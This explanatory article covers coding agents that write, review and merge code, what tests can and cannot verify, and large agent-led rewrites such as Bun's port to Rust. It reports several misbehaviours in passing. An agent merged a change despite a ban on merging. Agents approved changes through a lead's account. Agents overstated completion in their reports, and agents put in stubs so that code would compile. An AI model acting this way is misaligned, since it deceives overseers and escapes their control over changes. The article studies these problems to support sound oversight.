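# Code written, reviewed and merged by AI agents, and the limits of tests as a check

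## How a code change travels from request to release when agents do the work

Software teams keep a program's code in a shared store called a repository and update it one change at a time. For decades, people wrote these changes and other people read them before they became part of the program. Language models now do much of both jobs. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it judges a programming task done. A reviewing agent is a language model that reads a proposed change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. An agent-only pipeline is a process in which no person reads a change between the request for it and its arrival in the repository. Teams can consider working this way because they can run code to see what it does, without relying on its author's description. How far that evidence can replace a human reader depends on the checks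 each change goes through.

### One bug, from complaint to release

Suppose a company emails invoices to its customers, and one customer complains that the invoice of 31 December 2025 is dated 31 December 2026. An employee passes the complaint to a coding agent in a sentence or two. The agent searches the repository for the code that prints dates and finds the pattern "dd MMMM YYYY". The billing program is written in Java, where "YYYY" means the year to which the calendar week belongs, and the week containing 31 December 2025 counts as the first week of 2026. The pattern for the ordinary year is "yyyy". This is an old mistake that shows up on only a few days of the year.

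The agent replaces four letters and adds a test, a few lines of code that format 31 December 2025 and report a failure if the result is any other date. The new test joins the test suite, the programs that run a codebase on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. The older tests missed the bug because they tried only a date in June, when both patterns give the same answer.

So far the agent has worked on a branch, a separate line of the code where edits disturb nobody. To get the fix into the main version it opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can check before it goes in. GitHub's *About pull requests*, a help page of the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's code, lists what a pull request brings together: a description with room for discussion, the history of the edits, the results of automatic checks, and the "diff", a line-by-line comparison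 of old and new code. (Engineers at Meta use the word "diff" for the whole pull request.)

Opening the pull request starts continuous integration, or CI. A server builds the program with the change, runs the test suite and posts the results in the pull request. Teams often add other checks. GitHub's *Continuous integration* mentions security checks, linters that check style, and measurements of how much of the code the tests run. The date fix passes all of these checks.

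Next, a reviewing agent reads the diff. According to GitHub, its AI assistant Copilot usually takes less than 30 seconds once someone requests a review. By default, Copilot leaves a comment, which does not count as an approval. Repositories can also request Copilot reviews automatically on pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent, as GitHub (2026) announced in August.

In the example, the reviewing agent comments that the same faulty pattern also appears in the code for payment reminders. The coding agent fixes that file too and adds a second test. CI runs again, and the reviewing agent checks the new changes. Two rounds are enough here, but the loop can run much longer. Anthropic uses its Claude models to write roughly 90% of Claude Code, its coding agent. One Claude Code pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic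 Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

Merging a pull request makes the change part of the shared codebase. Meta's engineers call this "landing" the change. Many repositories use branch protection rules to set conditions for merging. According to Microsoft's *What are pull requests?*, these rules typically require at least one approving review from another collaborator and a pass on every required check, and the merge button stays disabled until the pull request meets them. Customers get the fix only when the team releases the new version. Some teams release on a schedule, while others use a program that deploys every merge.

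If a release stops invoices from going out, for example, the company has a production incident, a failure that affects users of the running software. The usual first remedy is a revert, which undoes the merged change. On GitHub, a revert is a new pull request that undoes the old one, according to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*, and a person or program has to merge it too. Teams often use the share of merges they later revert to measure how many bad changes got in.

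Software can already link these steps without a person in between. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes one setting that makes Claude try to fix any CI failure it detects, and another that makes it try to merge the pull request as well.

### Who approves the merge

Teams differ most in what they require before a merge. The most cautious have a person approve every merge. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a repository called Whelk that held 2,364 commits (saved sets of edits) after 108 days. Agents wrote most of the commits, but they are not allowed to merge. This ban was at first a sentence in an instructions file. On 24 September an agent merged a change anyway, and four days later Grazier moved the ban into the server's permissions, so the server now rejects any attempt by an agent to merge.

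Vendors of coding agents recommend or build in similar limits. In its guide to AI review, Anthropic tells teams to require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code. When a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count one from the employee who asked Copilot for the change, so someone else has to approve it. Under GitHub's rule, the employee who passed on the complaint in the date fix could not also give the required approval.

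Other teams ask for a person only when a merge looks risky and let software approve the rest. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes an AI reviewer at PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, that can approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers and is modelled on a system at Meta. Ordinary GitHub users can set up something similar. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have since September been able to count Copilot's approval toward the number a merge requires, and to limit this to chosen parts of the repository. The setting is off by default, and an approval lapses if anyone adds commits afterwards. A company could let Copilot alone approve the date fix if it touched only the invoice template, but not changes to the code that charges credit cards.

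Harjot Gill, who heads the AI code review company CodeRabbit, says in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. Gill would send changes to payment logic, authorization rules, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns the area. CodeRabbit also tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for review loses the exemption from human review until their record improves.

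In the most automated arrangement, a person asks for the change but nobody reads the code. People may have written the rules for merging it, or may monitor the running program afterwards. A company can use this arrangement for some changes and a stricter one for others. For example, agents might write, review and merge a fix to a date format, while a change to the payment code waits for an engineer to review it.

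The phrase "AI reviews AI" fits all of these arrangements, because it means that a model wrote the change and a model commented on it, whether or not a person also read it. Even a recorded human approval does not always show that a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined the pull requests of a London fintech start-up whose agents worked through their colleagues' GitHub accounts. Of 263 merges in the first half of October 2026, 71 rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, and GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by the lead. Some of these approvals passed on a decision the lead had made and others did not, but nobody recorded which were which.

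### How common it is

Researchers have to count such cases from traces that agents leave in public. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched GitHub events from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for signatures such as an AI vendor's account or the line that names Claude Code as co-author. They identified 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review by an AI product. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269; 4,773 pull requests had both kinds of review and are counted in each figure. In four-fifths of the same-product cases, Copilot both wrote and reviewed the change.

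Agent pull requests with an AI review, counted by the same method, rose from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third. Where timestamps allowed a measurement, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the reviewing product was different from the one that wrote the code, and 4.7 minutes when it was the same. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb attribute the gap mainly to which products happened to be reviewing.

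The counts are lower bounds. They miss agents that leave no signature, or one the researchers had not catalogued, and some ways of merging remove the signature from the record. The researchers also discarded 38% of their initial candidates, nearly all because the only sign of an agent was the branch name, which anyone can choose. The data also exclude companies' private repositories, which hold much commercial software. The true share could be higher or lower than 8.8%, because missing signatures reduce both the number of reviewed pull requests and the total. The data don't show how many of the 248,641 pull requests a person also reviewed, because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only AI reviews.

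*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) is the better source on human involvement. It covers 33,596 pull requests by agents in repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's mark of popularity. About 61% had no review activity and agents alone reviewed another 23%, so 84% had no recorded human participation. Agents reviewed about 35% of the pull requests in this sample, four times the share that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found across a much wider range of repositories, so the results depend heavily on which repositories are sampled.

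The 84% may include changes that someone looked at, because, as Duma and colleagues point out, a maintainer may inspect a pull request and leave no comment. In repositories that contained pull requests from both agents and people, they found recorded human participation in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. A lack of recorded participation is evidently normal on GitHub whoever wrote the code. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on people's.

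The figures are also becoming dated. Duma and colleagues drew on a public dataset called AIDev. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) used the same dataset and notes that more than nine-tenths of its pull requests date from the second and third quarters of 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different set of repositories for longer. Among merged pull requests by agents, the share without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% in early 2026, about the same as for pull requests by people. This looks like a return to caution, but that depends on how one counts the developer who set the agent to work. That developer was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's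 if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

Merges without any human involvement appear to be rare in the public record. Chung and Hassan traced 29,585 pull requests to their end and found 54 that an automated account had merged. A person had reviewed 33 of them before the merge. The other 21 make up 0.07% of the sample, which Chung and Hassan regard as an upper limit on merges that agents decided for themselves. That limit holds only if people decided the merges made from human accounts, and at Manji's start-up they often did not. The figure also covers only public projects in mid-2025, a year before Copilot's approvals could count.

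Surveys can cover private companies, but they rely on what people say. Kerner reports a survey of 377 people in the United States and Europe, released in November 2026 by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, and sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote, and 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before it merges. Together, these answers suggest that in most organizations where agents review their own code, developers also review it by hand. Respondents differed in how closely they read the code. While 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

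Teams hand review to agents because agents write code faster than people can read it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces a review product, reports that code per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year. If reading hours stay the same, that leaves a third of the time for each line. Customers tell Anthropic that review is a bottleneck for them too, and that many of their pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads". In the LeadDev survey, half of the respondents said that developers open at least 25% more pull requests than before they had AI tools, 67% said that pull requests have grown in size, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Vendors now sell tools to address this, and Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, describes one, a set of reviewing agents that Anthropic launched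 in November for teams held up by unread pull requests.

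## Why running a program gives evidence that reading a message does not

The test that the agent added with the date fix fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The agent also explains the faulty date pattern in the pull request description, but the test result doesn't depend on that explanation. The test would pass even if the explanation were wrong, and it would fail if the agent had written an excellent explanation but edited the wrong file.

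### What a test result rests on

Running code produces an output, but a test also needs a way to tell whether that output is right. Software engineers call this the oracle. In the date test, the oracle is the text "31 December 2025", which the agent typed in as the expected result. Other tests compare the output with that of an older version of the program, or check it against a rule, such as that the lines of an invoice must add up to its total.

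Once the oracle is in place, the computer runs the code and compares the results, so the author's account of the change doesn't affect the verdict. The author can still tamper with the test or tune the code to it, and coding agents sometimes do. Anyone with a copy of the repository can repeat the test in a fraction of a second, which is why CI can run it after every edit. A failure also shows where to look, for example by reporting that a particular function returned 2026 when the test expected 2025. A coding agent can start work from that without asking anybody.

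The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but people can do part of the work beforehand by writing test cases, which make each later check quick. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay, by contrast, may take longer than writing the essay.

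All of this depends on the oracle, which somebody has to supply. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent overlooks this, repairs the ordinary case, and writes a test for that case. The test passes, which is accurate for the ordinary case, but the function still fails on an empty list.

### What a reader can do with a message

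Agents also send one another plans, status reports and summaries. Suppose the coding agent in the invoice example had written, "No other file uses the faulty pattern." That sentence would have been clear and plausible but false, because the payment reminders used the pattern too. The reviewing agent discovered this by reading the code. An agent that received only the sentence could have judged little beyond whether it sounded right. It could also have shared the writer's mistake. A model that takes "YYYY" to mean the ordinary year will find no fault with a plan to use it.

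Agents' reports on their own work are sometimes wrong, and the errors usually make the work look more complete or successful than it was. In the scenarios of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classes 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected as overstated success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch than the one the requested pull request tracked.

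*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared final reports with the record of what each agent had done. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's admission of failure is more credible than its claim of success.

Asking an agent to check its work again does not necessarily help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which a developer told an agent to re-verify a whole feature, item by item. The agent replied that all 10 tasks were in place and the feature worked end to end. When the developer then tried to add an IP address, the database returned an error because a column did not exist.

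Even a reader who can see the evidence can be swayed by a good explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, varying only the explanation that came with each answer. The models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when there was no explanation, and 29.7% when there was an ordinary justification. Arguments built on deliberate persuasion techniques were no more effective than the ordinary justification. The models also rejected fewer of the right answers, so explanations made them more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna rejected fewer on a second set of images.

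Irrelevant text can also sway models that judge code. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked models to pick the better of two pieces of code and attached short notes that had no bearing on which one worked. When a GPT-based judge compared generated tests, a note that one answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia cut its accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. Attaching such a note to code does not change the result of running a test on it.

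### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts numbers on this difference. It gives the probability that a change is right once it has passed a check:

P(right | pass) = P(pass | right) × P(right) ÷ ( P(pass | right) × P(right) + P(pass | wrong) × P(wrong) )

The bar means "given", so P(pass | wrong) is the chance that a wrong change passes. In an invented example, 70% of an agent's changes are right, right changes pass the tests 98% of the time, and wrong ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 changes, 686 of the 700 right ones pass, and so do 60 of the 300 wrong ones. The probability that a passing change is right is therefore 686 ÷ 746, or about 92%.

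Suppose that 70% of the agent's messages are also right, and that a reader accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The reader's acceptance then raises the probability that a message is right from 70% to only 76%.

| Check (invented figures, 1,000 cases) | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted cases that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 686 | 60 | 92% |
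| Reader of messages | 665 | 210 | 76% |

The reader accepts right cases nearly as often as the tests do, so almost the whole gap comes from the wrong cases. The 60 in the table are false passes, wrong changes that get through every check applied to them, and the reader lets through more than three times as many. A right change is 4.9 times as likely as a wrong one to pass the tests (98 ÷ 20), while a right message is only 1.4 times as likely as a wrong one to satisfy the reader (95 ÷ 70). At a ratio of 1, the check would give no information. A second reader helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first reader's, and two language models often make the same mistakes.

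The invented reader is similar to the models that Cai and colleagues tested as judges. When answers came with an ordinary justification, those models accepted about 87% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Starting from the same 70% confidence that an answer is right, acceptance by such a judge would raise confidence to 74%, compared with 76% if the answer had no explanation. This is a rough calculation from averages over very different models, several of them small, and judging images is a different task from judging an agent's report.

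The formula does not favour code as such. If the tests let through 70% of wrong changes, a pass would raise confidence to only 77%, about the same as the reader's approval. Tests that an agent writes for itself can be even weaker. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to a program in stages and scored them with held-out tests, which the agents could neither see nor edit. The pass rate on the held-out tests averaged 52.9% when an agent's own tests had ended in a pass and 47.9% when they had ended in a failure, so running their own tests gave the agents very little evidence about whether their code was correct.

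### Second attempts, with and without new evidence

A check is also useful to the agent that made the mistake, if the agent can learn from the result. Early evidence on this came from reasoning problems. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to review and revise its answers to school arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds when the model had to decide for itself whether to revise. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 41.8% without it. Some of the gain with the key came simply from preventing the model from changing correct answers.

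Those models are now very old, and later work gives a more mixed picture. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Revision without new evidence lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, but raised it by more than 25 percentage points in some of the others. The outcome depends heavily on how accurate the first answers are. Phi-4-reasoning-plus first got 1,220 of 1,319 arithmetic problems right. On revision it corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers, more than a quarter, and spoiled 31 of the right ones, about 2.5%. It ended up four answers worse off because it had started with so many more right answers than wrong ones.

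Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to self-correction in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They found the largest and most consistent gains on SAT, a puzzle that involves assigning true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. The formula therefore served as an oracle, even though the models received no outside feedback. On general reasoning benchmarks, where the models could not check their answers so easily, they changed correct answers to wrong ones more often and gained less.

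The quality of tests can determine whether they help or harm a coding agent. Tao and colleagues kept one repair agent fixed, a small Qwen model, and changed only the source of its tests. The agent worked on real bugs from open-source Python projects in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. It fixed 61.2% of them without any supplied test, 57.3% with tests written by the same base model, 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6, and 69.4% with tests taken from the benchmark's own answer key. A test for a bug should fail on the faulty program and pass on the correct repair. Only 22.2% of the Qwen model's tests did so, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's.

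There is also evidence that running tests adds little to an agent's own work. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) forbade Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run tests on 200 bugs from the same family of benchmarks. The share of bugs fixed fell by 1.25 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be chance. When the agents could run code, between 81% and 100% of their failed repairs had passed the checks they chose. This is evidence against the idea that running code always makes an agent a better programmer, at least on well-described bugs that it can often fix in one edit. But it is much weaker evidence about how useful a test result is to everyone else, because Lin and colleagues needed the benchmark's own tests to find out which repairs had failed.

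### Errors that build up along a chain

In an agent-only pipeline, text passes through several models as a request becomes a plan, the plan becomes code and a summary, and the summary goes to a reviewer. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) put texts through chains of translations by language models and found that longer chains distorted the content more. Less random output and stricter instructions reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

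Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on something closer to office work. They gave the models documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation, and asked for edits that another edit could undo. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files again in date order. A perfect model would get the original back, so the original provides a correct answer to check against, which the task otherwise lacks. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% after two edits and 80.9% after twenty. Newer models may well lose less.

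In the main experiment by Laban and colleagues, Python was the only one of 52 fields in which most of the models, 17 of 19, had almost no loss. The models had no tools, so being able to run code does not explain the result. Wei argues that AI is easiest to train on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Models may therefore handle code well partly because their developers could check so much of it during training, and they may keep some of that skill when nobody runs the code. Laban and colleagues did not test this explanation.

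If a chain of agents runs the test suite after each step, the tests can catch an error before the next agent builds on it, whereas an error in a summary stays there until somebody checks it against the source.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

A reviewing agent is more likely to read a pull request's description than any other prose, and it can check that description against the code beside it. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from AIDev, the dataset that Duma and colleagues also used. They found a serious mismatch in 406, or 1.7%. Among the 432 fully or partly mismatched descriptions that they classified by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that the agent had not made. Another 22% left out significant changes.

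The 1.7% figure is unreliable. Gong and colleagues computed it from a score based on rough signs: whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. When tested on 600 pull requests that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the score caught only 55% of the real mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were not mismatches. It also cannot detect a description that names the right files but misstates what their code does.

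Projects merged 115 of the 406 badly mismatched pull requests (28.3%), compared with 80.0% of the rest. The lower rate might mean that reviewers notice false descriptions and reject them, but 234 of the 406 came from GitHub Copilot, and projects merged only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to watch for labels that mark unfinished work, so many of the rejected pull requests may have been abandoned drafts.

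Two other comparisons are more favorable to the agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used language models to score how close descriptions are in meaning to the code changes, and agents scored slightly higher than people, at 0.94 against 0.93 on one scale. Such a score mostly reflects whether the text and code deal with the same thing, so a sentence about handling empty lists would probably score well even if the code handles them wrongly. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents describe individual commits better than people do but are worse at summarizing a whole pull request, and the summary is what a reviewer usually sees first.

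*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% of whom said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. More than half (55.2%) said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was enough to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They were less ready to accept test coverage as sufficient for AI-written changes, which makes sense even when coverage is as high as the 92% in the example above, because the agent may have written the tests too. The paper recommends that review tools show separately what an agent has claimed and what a person has validated.

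### Claims with an oracle and claims without one

Much prose can be checked too, so a simple contrast between code and prose is misleading. A program can compare a quotation with its source, recompute a total or look up a citation, and a forecast can be compared with what happened. Anyone can check the claim "All 225 tests passed" by rerunning the tests. The studies of false reports were possible only because the researchers had logs of what the agents had opened and run. In one *AgentSWE* case, a Qwen model reported that all its citations resolved, one round after it was told that no matching citations had been found. A pipeline could catch that kind of false report without a model judging whether it sounds plausible.

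Code has some properties that no test run can establish. A test could try the invoice date on all 36,525 days of this century in a moment, but a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2 to the power of 128 possible inputs, too many for any test suite to cover. A machine-checked proof can cover every input if someone has correctly stated what to prove. Running the program also can't establish whether the next engineer will understand the code.

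*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single category. Some claims can be checked against an oracle, but doing so is slow or expensive. For example, a team can find out whether a new database can handle a year's traffic by paying for a trial or waiting. For other claims, nobody has anything to compare the answer with.

The useful distinction is between claims that have an oracle (a way to check whether they are true) and claims that do not, and both code and prose contain both kinds. Code has far more claims with an oracle, because a machine can already run a program, while a sentence usually needs work before anyone can check it mechanically. In the invoice case, running the program checks "the date now prints as 31 December 2025" in a fraction of a second, but only the customer can confirm "This is what the customer was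 complaining about."

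## How coding agents use tests, and why rewriting an existing program suits them best

The language model in a coding agent only reads and writes text. A program around it, often called a harness, carries out its commands and adds the results, such as the contents of a file or the output of a test run, to the text that the model reads next.

### From a failing test to the next edit

Suppose the company in the invoice example wants to move its billing program from Java to Python, and gives an agent one file to translate. The agent reads the file, writes a Python version and runs the tests. One test fails because a function that halves an amount returns −4 instead of −3 for a refund of 7 cents, entered as −7. The exact answer is −3.5, which Java's whole-number division rounds toward zero and Python's rounds down. The agent corrects the division, reruns the failing test, and then runs the other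 tests in case the correction broke something else. It stops when it judges the task done.

The agent checked the rounding because of the two numbers in the test failure. Without the test, it would have had little reason to look there, because the two languages round every positive amount the same way.

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into processor instructions. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that most of the effort went into the tests and their feedback, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the check is faulty. The program running the agents restarted each one as soon as it finished, so no agent could end the project by declaring it complete.

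Carlini also designed the test output for a model to read. The harness printed only a few lines and saved the rest to files, since pages of output would crowd out more useful text. Agents left alone would spend hours running tests, so a fast mode ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent kept the same sample from one run to the next, so it could tell whether its latest edit had broken anything. Different agents had different samples, and together they covered the whole suite. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added continuous integration with stricter rules to keep out changes that did this.

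An agent works toward whatever the check measures, even when the person wanted something else. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes this happening when he used agents to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The agents had instructions to get all the code to compile, and they replaced functions that would not compile with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but do no real work. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the stubs stopped within hours.

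### Dividing a large job

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, and at the peak about 64 copies of Claude worked at once on porting it to Rust. They first translated it file by file, which produced a complete Rust version that did not work. Compiling it gave about 16,000 errors. A script grouped the errors by the part of the program they came from, and 16 teams of four agents took the parts one after another. In each team, one agent fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes for faults, and one applied the reviewers' suggestions. Once the program ran, the agents worked through failing tests in the same way. Two days after the first CI run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

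Agents that share files can destroy each other's work. Two minutes into the main translation, one agent ran a command that set aside all unsaved changes in the shared folder, and another ran a command that discarded them. Sumner banned such commands. Carlini gave each agent its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file named after the task to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to pick another task.

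Running agents in parallel works well when there are hundreds of separate failures. It stopped working when Carlini's agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because the kernel either works as a whole or doesn't. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established C compiler known to handle the kernel. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the test moved some of them back to GCC and ran again. Halving the number of suspect files each time would find one bad file among 64 in six rounds. Different agents got different selections, so they found different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and Carlini needed another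 search method to find them.

### Comparing the old program with the new one

A rewrite allows an even more direct comparison called differential testing, in which a team gives the old and new programs the same input and compares the outputs. The old program serves as the oracle for any input that a script can generate. The billing company could generate a million invoices overnight, including refunds and leap days, and list every one on which the Java and Python versions differ, without anyone needing to know the correct totals.

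The more inputs the script generates, the less likely it is to miss a disagreement between the two programs. If they disagree on a share *p* of the inputs it generates, the chance that *n* independent comparisons miss every disagreement is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a disagreement on one input in 1,000, a thousand comparisons miss it 37% of the time, and ten thousand miss it about once in 22,000 attempts. But the calculation covers only the kinds of input that the script generates, so if it never generates a refund, comparing a million invoices will not reveal the rounding mistake.

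Willison (2026) quotes a developer whose project was almost ideal for this method. The developer used Claude Code and Codex to port part of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. That part reads JavaScript code and turns it into bytecode, simpler instructions that the engine can run. The Rust version's output had to match the C++ version's byte for byte. The developer checked both the bytecode and the syntax tree, an intermediate description of the code's structure, and reported no regressions (features that worked before a change and fail after it). The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks. A person supervised the work closely, using hundreds of small prompts and deciding what to port and in what order.

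Most programs are harder to compare. Two correct scientific programs, for example, may differ in the last decimal places because they add numbers in a different order. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that runs the original program and the rewrite on identical inputs and accepts small numerical differences within a stated limit. The add-on also tries unusual inputs and plants defects to see whether the tests catch them. It then reports the result as "proven", "partly proven" or "not proven", where "proven" means that the comparisons succeeded, not that there is a mathematical proof. Running both programs is safer than asking the model whether its translation is faithful, because models sometimes approve their own faulty translations.

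Some ports are held to a looser standard than matching output. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes using a model to translate the coding agent Codex from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and using scores on public benchmarks to guide improvements. Two agents can get the same score while solving different benchmark tasks or handling a user's files quite differently, so a matching score is much weaker evidence of a faithful port than matching output.

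### Three large projects

Three of the best-documented projects of this kind are the port of Bun, GitHub's port of the software that runs its Copilot agent, and Carlini's compiler. The costs in the table are for using the models.

| Project | Code produced | Time | People | Model cost | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | about 780,000 lines of Rust | 11 days | one engineer supervising | about $165,000 | Bun's existing test suite, reviewing agents |
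| Copilot runtime | over 800,000 lines of Rust | about 14.5 weeks | one engineer, with a team building parts and reviewing | about $120,000 | automated tests, human review |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines of Rust | two weeks | one researcher | just under $20,000 | compiler test suites, real programs, GCC |

All three accounts come from people whose employers sell the agents that did the work. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

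Bun had an unusually good test suite for a port. The tests are in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. The suite made almost 1.4 million checks on one Linux system. The team had used it on the Zig version for years, so the agents did not have to invent the expected results. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Before merging the port, Sumner checked that the tests were really running, read a lot of the new code beside the old, and waited until every test had passed on all six platforms. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year.

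The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether a condition holds. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every build, but the Rust form the agents chose is left out of the build that users get. This assertion also added a file to a list that Bun needed, so the feature worked in developers' builds but broke for some users. Another regression made the Rust version crash on text in a two-byte format that had an odd number of bytes, where the Zig version had ignored the leftover byte.

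In a third case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A test that generated small projects at random would never have reached that limit.

The main reason for choosing Rust was that its compiler rejects many common memory errors. Code marked "unsafe" is exempt from some of those checks, and when Sumner wrote, about 4% of the new code was in such blocks, mostly single lines that connect to other libraries. Even so, Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison found evidence of this in an ordinary installation, which contained a Bun version number newer than any public release. After the merge, the team began fuzzing Bun's parsers,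 the parts that read code and data files, by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. A hundred billion runs led to about 15 pull requests.

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it ported the Copilot runtime to Rust. The runtime is Copilot's harness, the software that manages its sessions, tools and calls to models. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the port, described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team replaced one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases during the port, so users were running a mixture of old and new code throughout. If a release caused problems, the team had a small number of recent replacements to suspect. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the two languages.

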